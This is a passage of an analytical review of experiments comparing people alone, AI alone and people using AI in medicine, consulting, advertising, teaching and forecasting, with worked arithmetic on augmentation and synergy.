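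The main analysis included 9,347 of the 9,691 enrolled patients. Experts judged that treatment had failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the LLM group and 2.0% in the other group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the LLM, with an interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. The best estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more.

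The result changed direction after adjustment, which is a reason for caution. The change probably comes partly from the uneven spread of patients, since one clinic had 1,088 patients in the LLM group and only 401 in the other group. Adjusting for this is reasonable, but the evidence of a benefit would be stronger if the raw figures also showed one.

A review of 2,000 visits was more favourable, finding that officers with the LLM had about 1.7 times the odds of recording an appropriate diagnosis and an appropriate treatment plan. Agweyu and colleagues take this as evidence of better care. The result could also partly reflect better notes, because the LLM's advice responded directly to what officers had written. The trial found no clear difference in whether officers prescribed antibiotics correctly or diagnosed high blood pressure.

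Better decisions might still have helped some patients without changing the main result much, because about 98% of patients had no treatment failure even without the LLM. A trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest effect on rare events such as hospitalisation or death.

Officers also left much of the LLM's good advice unused. Experts examined 1,000 cases in which the LLM had issued its most serious alert, and rated 918 of its responses as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in only 195 cases and partly in 573. The experts thought the officers' decision about whether to follow it was unjustified in 716 cases. In at least 521 of those, officers had followed the advice only partly or not at all. But the officers had seen the patients, and may have had reasons they didn't write down.

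The trial had no AI-alone arm. Researchers could have graded the LLM's own diagnoses and plans. *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, a pilot trial of discharge summaries and referral letters, did something similar by including 48 LLM drafts that no doctor had edited. But grading the LLM's diagnoses and plans would still have credited the AI with the work of the officers who questioned and examined the patients.

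### Two years of AI in hospital radiology

Doctors may change how they treat an AI's advice as they use it every day. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced an AI that looks for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. Across more than 100,000 scans, radiologists agreed with the AI 84% of the time when it flagged a clot and 97% of the time when it didn't. They rejected 30% of its positive findings at first and 12% by the second year.

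The number of scans each radiologist read per month nearly doubled, and patient mortality didn't change. This is encouraging, but the hospitals did not introduce the AI at random, and mortality wouldn't reveal every missed clot. Radiologists' agreement with the AI doesn't show that the readings were accurate either, because radiologists may have learned that the AI was usually right, or they may have started to check its findings less carefully.

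### When someone has to gather the facts

In a written case, someone has already chosen the questions, examined the patient and decided which details to include. Brodeur and colleagues came closer to real care by using unedited records of 79 emergency patients at a Boston hospital. They compared OpenAI's o1 model with two experienced doctors at three points. The table shows how often each gave the exact diagnosis or a very close one.

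| Stage | o1 | First doctor | Second doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival and triage | 65.8% | 54.4% | 48.1% |
| Emergency doctor's assessment | 69.6% | 60.8% | 50.6% |
| Admission to hospital | 79.7% | 75.9% | 68.4% |

The model's lead over the better doctor fell from nine patients at triage to three at admission, as more information became available. The model and the doctors all worked from the records, so none of them had to obtain the information. The comparison included only two doctors, which is a small sample of the profession.

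Other tests require the AI to gather information itself. Medical Economics describes a test in which a Microsoft system had a budget of $8,000 to work on 56 difficult cases. It reached the correct diagnosis about four times as often as doctors did, and at lower cost. But the doctors had no access to colleagues, textbooks or the internet, so the comparison is weak evidence of how they would do in a hospital. The magazine also describes simulated patient examinations in which an AI received favourable ratings for taking a medical history 85% of the time, compared with 50% for doctors.

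Video consultations are harder for AI because it also has to watch and listen. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's AI co-clinician beats GPT-5.4 in blind doctor tests* reports on 120 simulated visits in which ten doctors played patients. The AI corrected a patient's inhaler technique and guided others through movements to check for a shoulder injury, but it did worse than experienced doctors. The simulated visits were probably easier than real ones, since a doctor playing a patient knows which symptoms matter and can describe them clearly.

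## Business and other office work

Business researchers have run some of the largest experiments on AI at work, but few compare people, AI, and people using AI. OpenAI's GDPval compares AI models with professionals but only calculates what the two might achieve together. Experiments at Boston Consulting Group and Procter & Gamble compared people with and without AI but didn't score the AI by itself. An advertising study does cover all three, and its results depend on how people and AI divided the job.

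### How GDPval chose its tasks

For *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) chose 44 occupations from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product (GDP). In each sector, they chose the occupations with the highest total wages among those that consist mainly of computer work. An occupation qualified if at least 60% of its tasks were digital, weighted by frequency and importance. The tasks came from a US government database, and GPT-4o classified them. The occupations include lawyers, nurses, journalists and industrial engineers, and together earn about $3 trillion a year.

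The professionals who wrote the tasks had at least four years' experience in their occupation, and an average of 14. Each task is based on something they had produced at work. It consists of a request, often with reference files, and the finished product, such as a spreadsheet, a slide deck or a legal memo. Reviewers checked each of the 1,320 tasks five times on average. The published results come from 220 tasks, five per occupation. Half of those 220 take a professional five hours or more.

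These tasks are better defined than most jobs, because the request contains the full context and the benchmark leaves out work that depends on company software, unwritten knowledge or talking to other people. In a side experiment, the researchers cut the requests to 42% of their length by removing details such as where to find a figure in the files. GPT-5 did worse on the shorter requests, mainly because it had trouble working out the missing context, though professionals might have done worse too.

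Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a test of AI agents on tax work, deliberately keeps some of this mess. In one task, a client asks whether to sell her flat in October 2026 or January 2027. The agent correctly found that she would satisfy the residence rule for a large tax exemption on either date. But it didn't warn her that she would stop satisfying it around the end of August 2027, which she would need to know if the sale was delayed.

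Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, reject choosing tasks by share of GDP, because they expect the first large AI revenues to come from a few fields such as chip design, finance and law. The best model scores 12% on their benchmark. But a low score on very hard tasks doesn't show that a model is behind professionals unless professionals attempt the same tasks.

### Wins against professionals

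In GDPval, another professional from the same occupation read the request and files, then ranked the unlabelled human and AI products. Each comparison took over an hour. Every model did each task three times, and three graders judged each attempt. A model's nine verdicts on a task all compare its work with the same human product, so the number of tasks limits the precision of its win rate. With 220 tasks, the 95% interval around a win rate near 50% could extend up to seven percentage points either way.

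The blinding was imperfect. The researchers removed model names from the files but did not change the style, and Grok's output sometimes identified it by name.

Claude Opus 4.1 did best in the first results. Graders rated its work as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. It was strongest on appearance, such as slide layout, while GPT-5 was strongest on accuracy. Models did best on tasks of up to two hours, and their win rates fell as tasks got longer.

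GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors. More than half of its PDF files had stray black squares, which disappeared when the researchers told it to check images of its pages before submitting. This prompt raised its win rate by five points. A person using GPT-5 could have fixed many of these errors in minutes, so its score understates how useful its drafts were.

Arora (2025), in *GDPVAL*, gives a score of 70.9% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in December 2025. The website Aigazine explains that this score counts ties as well as wins, and reports 74.1% for the more expensive GPT-5.2 Pro. Because ties count, two equally good authors would each score above 50%. If a fifth of comparisons were ties, they would each score 60%, and GPT-5.2 would have won 50.9% of its comparisons outright and lost 29.1%.

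These year-old figures are the most recent readily available win rates against professionals. In June 2026 Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, ranked Claude Opus 4.8 first on its own version of GDPval with 1,890 points, but the points only compare models with each other. *GPT-6 Astra*, a later OpenAI announcement, describes the model of that name as state of the art in professional work, so a current win rate would probably be well above 74%.

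### Trying the AI first

Patwardhan and colleagues also estimate how much time a professional could save with AI. The professional asks a model to do the task, reviews the result and does the whole task alone if the result isn't good enough. The expected time is

Expected time = M + R + (1 − w) × H

A professional takes an average of 404 minutes to do a task without AI. GPT-5 takes about 4.5 minutes, and reviewing its work takes the professional 109. GPT-5's win rate is 0.39, and the calculation below assumes that the professional does the task without AI in the other 61% of cases. The expected time with GPT-5 is then 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 = 360 minutes, so the professional works 404 / 360 = 1.12 times as fast.

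Trying the AI saves time only if w is greater than (M + R) / H, which is about 28% here. If the professional keeps asking for new attempts until one is good enough, the expected time becomes (M + R) / w, or 291 minutes for GPT-5.

| Model | Win rate | Speed with one attempt | Speed with repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 0.87× | 0.46× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 1.02× | 1.06× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 1.08× | 1.28× |
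| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 1.12× | 1.39× |

With GPT-5.2's score of 70.9% and the other numbers unchanged, one attempt would make the professional 1.75 times as fast.

All of these speeds are calculated, because GDPval has no co-created arm in which people were observed working this way. The calculation also assumes that the professional recognises every AI product that is worse than their own would have been. The graders could compare the AI's product with a human one, but a professional at work would have only the AI's. Someone who always chose correctly would be like the perfect chooser in the wine auction example, so the formula assumes synergy that nobody has measured.

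Redoing the whole task is often unnecessary, which makes the estimate too pessimistic. Other experts rated about 29% of a sample of GPT-5's losing products as bad or catastrophic, and most of the rest as usable. That makes about 18% of all GPT-5's work unusable (0.61 × 0.29). A professional who redid only those tasks would be about 2.2 times as fast, but would also hand in many products slightly worse than their own. About 3% of the losing products were catastrophic, or one in 55 of everything GPT-5 produced. The formula doesn't account for the harm from missing one of those.

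Long tasks push the estimate the other way, because the AI fails more often on them and they take longest to redo. The published speeds match a calculation from average times and average win rates, which misses this effect. Suppose the AI succeeds on 60% of 100-minute tasks and 20% of 700-minute tasks, with equal numbers of each, and each review takes 109 minutes. Using the averages of 400 minutes and 40%, the expected time is 349 minutes, a saving of 51 minutes. Calculating the time for each task separately and then averaging gives 409 minutes, so trying the AI first adds nine minutes.

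Repeated attempts have a similar problem, because asking again achieves nothing if a model always succeeds on the same 39% of tasks and always fails on the others. Patwardhan and colleagues point out that people can improve their prompt after each failure. This would help, but measuring how much requires observing people as they do it.

Even the time without AI is uncertain. The experts reported it themselves, and other professionals checked their reports. Elsewhere, the paper gives a different average for the same 220 tasks, 9.5 hours. With that average, the speedup from one attempt with GPT-5 would be 1.24 instead of 1.12.

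### Boston Consulting Group in 2023

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* describes a 2023 experiment in which 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group worked without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short training in prompting. About half did 18 small tasks involved in developing a new shoe, such as listing ideas and drafting a press release. Earlier tests had shown that GPT-4 could do these tasks well.

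The others advised a fictional company on which of its brands had the most potential for growth. The researchers designed this case so that pasting it into GPT-4 would produce the wrong answer. The spreadsheet looked complete, but details in the interviews with company insiders changed the conclusion.

| Average result | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe tasks: quality, 1–10 | 4.38 | 5.68 | 5.86 |
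| Shoe tasks: share completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Brand case: correct recommendation | 84% | 71% | 60% |
| Brand case: coherence and persuasiveness, 1–10 | 5.86 | 6.90 | 7.33 |
| Brand case: minutes spent | 38 | 31 | 26 |

On the shoe tasks, the consultants with AI did more work, did it better and reached the last question about 25% faster. Those who had scored lower on a first task without AI gained the most, but luck on that task probably explains part of the difference. The same could be true of the law students who used GPT-4.

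On the brand case, consultants with GPT-4 were less likely to be right but more convincing. Graders didn't know the correct answer and judged only how well the consultants argued. They gave higher marks to recommendations written with AI, even among the wrong ones. The group that was wrong most often got the highest marks for argument. The AI group that also received training may have done worse than the one that didn't, but the difference could be chance (p = 0.08).

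The researchers chose the brand case because it would mislead, so the loss shows that GPT-4 could lead capable people to wrong answers, but not how often it did so in ordinary consulting. The model also dates from April 2023. A current model might notice what the interviews imply, and the same consultants would then probably gain from using it.

Nobody scored GPT-4's answers on their own, so, as with the patent lawyers, the consultants may have improved its work on the shoe tasks or made it worse. On the brand case, synergy was at best −14 points for consultants with GPT-4 alone and −24 for those who also had training, because synergy can't exceed augmentation. Both groups still did much better than GPT-4 probably would have, since it tended to get the case wrong. They often corrected its answer, but not often enough to match colleagues who worked without it.

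### A complete-looking answer to the wrong question

Newer models can still mislead people in this way. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) gave twenty professionals an AI agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and thirty minutes to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company. However, the data didn't record who had left.

When the agent was given the task in a single prompt, it made up its own definition of who had left. For example, it might count people who attend few meetings as leavers, then use meeting attendance to "predict" who will leave. Such a model can be over 90% accurate without showing anything about who leaves. Eleven of the fifteen participants who finished with a trained model had made this mistake.

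Participants who delegated more completed more of the task but were more likely to submit invalid work. Those with more expertise in data science tended to break the problem into parts and question the agent's choices, and they finished less of the task. The study had only twenty participants and a thirty-minute limit, so the deadline may explain this as much as expertise does. Nobody did the main task without AI, so the study also can't show whether using the agent led to more invalid work than working alone would have.

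### One person with AI or two without

*The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether working with a colleague, with AI, or with both improves employees' proposals. The experiment randomly assigned 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble, the consumer goods company, to work alone or in pairs, with or without AI, on real product development problems.

Individuals using AI matched the performance of pairs working without it. This comparison is more useful to a manager than one with a single unaided person, because hiring a second employee is a realistic alternative to AI and costs another salary. Matching performance doesn't establish equivalence, though, unless the results also pass an equivalence test.

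Without the AI, research staff leaned towards technical solutions and commercial staff towards commercial ones, but both groups wrote balanced proposals when they used it. Dell'Acqua and colleagues conclude that AI can provide some of the benefits of a human teammate.

Without an AI-alone arm, nobody can tell whether the employees added anything to the AI's proposals, such as knowledge of what the company could make. If they added nothing, the company could generate proposals without assigning employees to write them.

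### Whether people's work becomes more alike

Balanced proposals from both groups are also indirect evidence that AI makes people's work more similar. The experiment shows that one difference between two professions shrank, but it doesn't prove that their ideas converged, because two balanced proposals can still be for entirely different products.

Similarity does little harm when a client needs one sound legal opinion, but it does more when a company collects many ideas to find an excellent one. Suppose ten people's ideas average 60 points without AI, with a standard deviation of 15. The best of the ten will score about 83 on average. If AI raises the average to 66 but reduces the standard deviation to 8, the best will score only about 78.

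Quality scores alone can't show whether AI makes people's ideas more alike. At Boston Consulting Group, consultants' quality scores on the shoe tasks varied slightly more with AI (standard deviations of 0.61 without training and 0.52 with it) than without AI (0.45). But consultants could all propose the same shoe and still differ in how well they describe it. A study would have to compare the ideas themselves, including those from AI working alone. Repeated answers from one model could be more alike than the work of people who use it, or people could all steer it towards the same obvious choice.

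### Ads by people, by AI and by both

MBI Deep Dives' *Digital Advertising's "Bitter Lesson" Moment* describes a study in which Lee, Todri, Adamopoulos and Ghose, from New York University and Emory University, compared all three kinds of work in picture ads for beauty products. Human experts had made the first set of ads for a real retailer. AI made the second set by adding faces, scenery or artistic filters to those ads while keeping the layout. AI tools such as Midjourney made the third set, which was new, from written prompts. Nearly 700 people rated ads in a laboratory experiment, and the researchers measured how often people clicked on ads in a four-month Google campaign.

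The abstract of Compass Lexecon's *The Impact of Visual Generative AI on Advertising Effectiveness* (2025) reports that ads made by AI got up to 19% more clicks than ads made by experts. Experts' ads altered with AI showed no statistically significant improvement over the originals. *AI Advertising Effectiveness 2025*, by Dataïads, which sells AI advertising software, gives the click rates as 3.73% for the experts' ads and 4.44% for the AI's, so substitution is +0.71 percentage points. If the altered ads did exactly as well as the originals, augmentation is zero and synergy is −0.71 points.

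The altered ads could still have been somewhat better or worse than the originals. The campaign showed ads about 106,000 times across ten conditions. If each condition had an equal share, the 95% interval for the difference between two of them would be about ±0.5 percentage points.

According to The Decoder's *Telling consumers an ad is AI-generated cuts clicks by 31 percent*, people found the altered ads less realistic and were less keen to buy as a result. This is probably why the ads did badly. An AI that makes a new picture can choose the light, background and composition together, while one that adds a face to a finished ad has to fit it into somebody else's design.

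The result therefore applies only to co-creation in which a person finishes the work and AI then changes it. None of the three approaches let a designer keep the AI's good changes and reject the rest, or start from the AI's ad and improve it, so the study doesn't show that designers should stay out of the process. The AI-made ads also involved some human help, because the researchers wrote the prompts.

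Letting the AI redesign the packaging in the picture raised clicks by about another 15%, but a company can use such an ad honestly only if it also changes the actual packaging. The campaign didn't measure sales.

AI ads lost their advantage when they disclosed the use of AI. NYU Stern's *The AI Advertising Paradox* reports that labelled AI ads had a click rate of 2.56%, which was 31.5% lower than the rate for unlabelled ads by human experts. An advertiser who had to label AI content would therefore have done better with the experts' ads.

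### Why other advertising studies disagree

Syracuse University's *Newhouse Research Finds AI Ads Fall Short on Sales Impact* (2026) reports the opposite ranking. The market research company Ipsos and two faculty members paired ten existing ads for brands such as Cheerios and Visa with versions made entirely by AI from the same brief. Among 3,000 viewers, the human-made ads scored eleven points above Ipsos's benchmark for predicted short-term sales and the AI ads five points below it.

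Viewers could hardly tell AI ads from human ads. Only 13% of those who saw an AI ad were at least somewhat confident that AI had made it, the same share as among those who saw a human ad. Bias against AI is therefore unlikely to explain the gap.

The type of ad is a better explanation. AI did best when the brief was simple and about the product, as it is for most beauty banners, and worse when the brief called for a story or emotion. Large brands had also already chosen to run the human ads, whereas the AI versions had not gone through such a selection. Ten pairs of ads are too few to show how AI would do in advertising generally.

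Other results are mixed. INFORMS's *AI-Generated Ads Dramatically Outperform Human Designers in Live Campaign* (2026) describes an AI system whose ads attracted more clicks than those of human designers. The system also beat an AI model trained only to make attractive pictures, so how a company sets up its AI also matters. In *The Impact of Collaboration with AI Technology on Human Performance*, Cao (2025) found that raters preferred human-written short text ads on Twitter to AI-written ones. Cao also separated ads that AI had edited from ads that people had revised after seeing AI examples, a kind of distinction the beauty study lacks.

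### Feedback that nobody had to write

The studies described so far scored work that people were asked to produce, but AI can also affect whether people do optional work at all. *AI Assistance for Discretionary Work* (Mahinpei, Dean and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a machine learning course at Princeton with 11 teaching assistants and 88 students. After grading an answer, a teaching assistant was randomly shown either an AI draft of written feedback or no draft. The teaching assistant could edit the draft, send it, ignore it or write something else.

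Students received feedback 10.8 percentage points more often when a draft appeared (95% interval about 8.6 to 13.0). The feedback was also longer. Students found it about as useful as feedback given without a draft, and expert evaluators generally preferred it because it was more specific.

The drafts didn't save time. Assistants took about as long to write each piece of feedback with a draft as without one, and because they wrote more feedback, they spent 10.6 seconds more per answer on average. In interviews, they said the drafts helped them get started and put into words what they had already noticed.

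Average quality also misses most of the benefit, because it covers only the feedback that students received. Suppose assistants comment on 20% of answers without drafts and 31% with them, and every comment is worth four points. Average quality is four in both conditions, but if missing feedback counts as zero, students get 0.8 points per answer without drafts and 1.24 with them.

The experiment may overstate the gain because the same assistants saw drafts for some answers and not others, so they could have saved their effort for the answers with drafts. Keeping each assistant in one condition, with or without drafts, would avoid this, but 11 assistants are too few for such a comparison. Feedback became rarer in both conditions as the semester went on, though the gap between them remained.

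Assistants reviewed the AI's drafts before students received them. Sending every draft automatically would have given students feedback on every answer without taking any of the assistants' time, so whether involving the assistants was worthwhile depends on how many mistakes they caught. Scoring both the unedited drafts and the feedback the assistants sent would show how much their editing improved the drafts.

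## When people using AI beat both people alone and AI alone

Few of the business experiments scored the AI by itself, but two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, include studies that did. In both, people using AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone. Results varied widely between experiments, and a simple model of disagreements between people and AI helps explain why.

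### The same pattern with older and newer AI

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Most tested older kinds of AI, such as image classifiers. *AutoAnalysis*, by Vaccaro and colleagues, included only studies of generative AI, and the two papers have almost no studies in common.

| | 2024 | October 2026 |
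|---|---|---|
| Papers | 74 | 420 |
| Experiments | 106 | 451 |
| Effect sizes for augmentation | 370 | 1,955 |
| Average augmentation (95% interval) | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Effect sizes for synergy | 370 | 171 |
| Average synergy (95% interval) | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

The 2024 analysis included only experiments that tested people alone, AI alone, and people using AI. The 2026 analysis also included experiments that didn't test AI alone, so only 9% of its effect sizes, from 54 experiments, can measure synergy. Those 54 experiments may differ from the rest. For example, researchers may be more likely to test AI alone on tasks it does well, which would lower the synergy estimate.

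The fall from −0.23 to −0.35 doesn't show that teamwork got worse. Chance could easily produce a 0.12 difference between estimates this uncertain, and leaving out eight outlying experiments changes the 2026 figure to −0.20. Part of the shortfall also comes from the built-in bias against synergy, which is about 0.1 standard deviations in an evenly matched study with thirty solutions per arm.

Augmentation may be somewhat overestimated. In both analyses, smaller experiments reported larger gains, as would happen if small studies with disappointing results often went unpublished. Neither analysis found clear evidence of this for synergy.

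### A review carried out by AI agents

AI agents did nearly all the work of the 2026 review. They started with 1,759 records from a database search and twelve earlier reviews, then followed citations in both directions until they had 15,495 records. One agent read the titles and abstracts and kept 2,403 papers. Others read the full texts, kept 420 papers and extracted the averages, spreads and sample sizes. The process reruns on a schedule, so new papers change the estimates.

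The researchers checked 30 papers at each of three stages. An auditing agent, built on a model from a different company, checked its own samples of 30. It agreed with 90% of the decisions on abstracts and 83% of those on full texts. It disagreed on the other full texts because it couldn't open the papers. It found no errors in the averages, spreads or sample sizes.

Although no errors were found in 30 papers, up to about one paper in ten could still have errors. The result also doesn't cover judgement calls, such as whether an experiment divided the work between people and AI. Vaccaro and colleagues describe their own checks as a sanity check and acknowledge that models from different companies may make similar mistakes. Scattered errors would hardly change the averages, because they come from so many papers, but could have more effect on findings based on a few experiments.

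### What goes with better results

The clearest predictor of augmentation and synergy is whether people or the AI do better alone. In the 2024 analysis, synergy averaged +0.46 when people were stronger and −0.54 when the AI was stronger. Augmentation was larger when the AI was stronger, at 0.74, and the 2026 analysis also found larger augmentation in that case. A stronger AI gives people more to gain, but people using it have to outperform that AI to show synergy. The 2024 figures imply that when the AI was stronger, its average lead over people was roughly 1.3 standard deviations (0.74 + 0.54), and people using it closed a little over half of that gap.

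In the 2024 analysis, synergy also varied with the type of task. It averaged −0.27 when people chose between fixed options and +0.19 when they created something, such as a text or an image. The difference between the two was statistically significant, but the +0.19 was not significantly different from zero, because it came from only 34 effect sizes. In the 2026 analysis, people alone and AI alone did about equally well on creative tasks, while AI was well ahead on decisions. Creative work may therefore have shown more synergy in 2024 partly because the AI wasn't far ahead of people.

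Augmentation and synergy were both higher in the 2026 analysis when people and AI handled different parts of a task. The 2024 analysis included only three experiments that divided the work in advance. Their average synergy was +0.22, with an interval from −0.42 to +0.87.

Other predictors apply only to augmentation. In the 2026 results, augmentation was larger when the AI explained its answers and smaller when the participants were crowdworkers, people recruited online for small paid tasks. Neither feature made a clear difference in the 2024 results.

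These associations don't show what causes better results. Researchers may divide the labour mainly on tasks that split naturally, or when they already know which part each side does well. The 2026 analysis also didn't correct for testing many predictors. Its p-value for the association between divided labour and synergy is 0.031. If ten independent predictors had no effect, there would still be about a 27% chance that at least one would have a p-value that low. A better test would randomly assign people to divide a task with the AI or to do all of it with the AI's advice.

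### When there is one right answer

Suppose a task has a single right answer. A person and an AI each propose an answer, and the person then decides which to hand in. The person alone is right 70% of the time. The table compares working with an AI that is right 80% of the time and with one that is right 95% of the time.

| | 80% AI | 95% AI |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 60% | 68% |
| Only the person right | 10% | 2% |
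| Only the AI right | 20% | 27% |
| Both wrong | 10% | 3% |
| Best possible joint result | 90% | 97% |
| Disagreements the person must settle correctly to beat the AI | over 67% | over 93% |

Joint accuracy is the share of cases in which both are right, plus the share in which only one is right and the person picks the right answer:

Joint accuracy = both right + s × (only the person right + only the AI right)

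Here s is the share of those disagreements that the person settles correctly. With the 80% AI, joint accuracy is (60 + 30s)%, which is above 80% only if s is more than two thirds. The person would settle exactly two thirds correctly by always following the AI, so they have to do better than that to beat the AI alone. With the 95% AI, they have to settle more than 27 of every 29 disagreements correctly.

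Augmentation is much easier to achieve. If the person working with the AI that is 80% accurate settles every disagreement by tossing a coin, their joint accuracy is 75%. That is five points above the person alone and five below the AI alone, and it takes no skill in judging the AI's answers.

Campagner and colleagues prove a more general version in their paper on formal conditions for synergy. If the AI is the stronger partner and people never abandon an answer that both agree on, joint work beats both if and only if people who override the AI are right more often than wrong. With the 80% AI, a person who correctly overrides it in half of the cases where only the person is right gains five points. Wrongly overriding it in a quarter of the cases where only the AI is right cancels that gain. With the 95% AI, the same skill gains just one point, and wrongly overriding it in one of every 27 cases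 where only the AI is right cancels the gain.

These conditions follow from arithmetic, so they don't explain why people choose well or badly. They do tell researchers what to count.

### Why it helps if the person is stronger

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI. That is plausible, but the same pattern could arise even if everyone judged AI answers equally well.

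Suppose people tend to favour their own answers. They keep their answer 90% of the time when only they are right, and switch to the AI's answer 40% of the time when only the AI is right. Both are right in 60% of cases, only the stronger partner is right in 20%, and only the weaker partner is right in 10%.

| | Person stronger | AI stronger |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 80% | 70% |
| AI alone | 70% | 80% |
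| Person using AI | 82% | 77% |
| Augmentation | +2 | +7 |
| Synergy | +2 | −3 |

When people prefer their own answers to the AI's, working with a weaker AI produces better results than either gets alone. With a stronger AI, the same preference makes the combination do worse than the AI alone, but it still improves on people alone by more than a weaker AI does. Both meta-analyses found this larger improvement when the AI was stronger. People made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, so this preference could have affected most of the results.

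### Overriding the AI when it is right

Campagner and colleagues counted right and wrong decisions in seven clinical studies. Doctors first gave their own answer, then saw the AI's and made a final decision. In five of the studies the AI was simulated. The last three columns below are calculated from those counts.

| Task | Wrongly kept own answer | Wrongly followed AI | Disagreements settled correctly | Needed for synergy | Synergy (points) |
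|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI scans | 238 | 21 | 49% | 56% | −3.0 |
| Heart tracings | 102 | 12 | 55% | 68% | −3.6 |
| Videos, possible bleeding | 649 | 75 | 52% | 68% | −5.6 |
| Videos, small-bowel lesions | 350 | 61 | 56% | 57% | −0.5 |
| Videos, ulcerative colitis | 345 | 141 | 58% | 55% | +1.6 |
| Videos, colorectal lesions | 251 | 540 | 69% | 58% | +3.4 |
| Spinal X-rays | 9 | 5 | 86% | 52% | +9.4 |

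The simple model predicts the correct direction in all seven studies, even though doctors sometimes changed an answer that the AI agreed with. As in the 2024 meta-analysis, the three studies with synergy are the ones where doctors alone did better than the AI alone. The smallest differences could be due to chance, and the X-ray study had only seven doctors and twelve images.

In the four studies without synergy, doctors seem to have relied on the AI too little. By Campagner and colleagues' counts, they wrongly kept their own answer about six to eleven times as often as they wrongly followed the AI. With the knee scans, they kept their own answer in 440 of 507 disagreements. Answering first may have made them more attached to their answers. Campagner and colleagues instead call the failures a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it, and they warn that users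 may come to rely on such an AI too much.

### Following the AI when it is wrong

Other people follow the AI too readily. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) describes a mammography experiment in which radiologists' accuracy fell from about 80% to between 20% and 45% when a supposed AI gave wrong suggestions. More experienced radiologists did better, but their accuracy fell too. The paper also cites an experiment in which recruiters with a better AI read résumés less carefully and made worse decisions than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one.

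*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* tested a milder form of help on questions where OpenAI's GPT-5-mini had the lowest confidence in its answer. Participants saw the model's two likeliest answers, each with a short explanation. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 points on questions the model had answered correctly, and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points on questions it had answered incorrectly. They also tended to stick with the first suggestion, even when the second was right.

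The right remedy therefore depends on which mistake is more common. Advice to be sceptical of the AI might have helped the radiologists in the mammography experiment, but it would probably have worsened the knee scan results. An organisation could find out which mistake its staff make more often by giving them cases with known answers and recording their answers before and after they see the AI's.

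### Errors that people and AI share

Even perfect judgement about whose answer to use helps little if people and AI fail on the same cases. If a person who is right 70% of the time and an AI that is right 80% of the time made errors independently, the person would be right and the AI wrong in 14% of cases (0.7 × 0.2). In the model above, the figure is 10% because the two share some errors. If the AI were right whenever the person was, the two together could not beat the AI alone.

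People and AI make different mistakes on at least some tasks. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) compared them on 3,957 items related to AI safety. Groups of unaided people were right and the AI wrong on 12.7% of items, so always choosing whichever was right would have raised accuracy from the AI's 65.3% to 78.0%. None of the methods tested captured this gain reliably. People with AI assistance corrected fewer of the AI's errors, and rules for choosing between the human and AI answers didn't consistently improve accuracy.

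Forecasts leave less room for improvement. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) found that the correlation between people's errors and those of GPT-5 models was 0.96 for forecasts of events and 0.22 for predictions of social science experiment results. The first figure probably overstates how similarly people and AI think, because two cautious forecasters who both give an event a 50% chance will miss by the same amount in the same direction whatever happens.

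Byun and Wilder also prove that shared errors are a problem for someone who doesn't know how good the AI is. A person who knows exactly how the AI's answers relate to the truth can benefit from any new information in them. Without that knowledge, they can be sure of improving on their own forecast if the AI's errors tend to go in the opposite direction from theirs. If the errors tend to go in the same direction, a guaranteed improvement requires a more informative AI or a less accurate person. This guarantee only covers doing better than the person alone, and guaranteeing that the person using AI also beats AI alone would be harder.

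The researchers tried prompts that told the model to reason differently from people or to look for what others had missed. Only one of twelve combinations of prompt and task made the correlation negative. In that case, combining the human and AI forecasts lowered the error by about 6% compared with the best use of the human forecast alone.

### Whether the AI's confidence is informative

When people and an AI disagree, people could settle more of the disagreements correctly if the AI's confidence showed which of its answers were wrong. Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested this with 110 people, who watched three-second animations and judged which of four colours had the most dots. In each of 100 rounds, they gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and confidence, had a chance to change their own answer, and then learned the right one.

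Each person worked with one of five AI assistants. In the table, AUC measures how well the AI's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| AI accuracy | AUC of its confidence | People before advice | People after advice | Synergy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% | +1 |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% | +3 |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% | +7 |
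| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% | +12 |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% | +21 |

The last assistant was no more accurate than the people using it, but they did as well with it as with the best of the others because they could tell from its confidence when to ignore it. They also used this information well. If the person's errors and the AI's were independent, someone who followed the AI whenever it was right and otherwise relied on their own answer would reach about 84% accuracy with the fourth assistant and 81% with the fifth.

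An AI's confidence can match its accuracy on average and still be useless for deciding which of its answers to reject. For example, if an AI reports 66% confidence in every answer and is right 66% of the time, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers.

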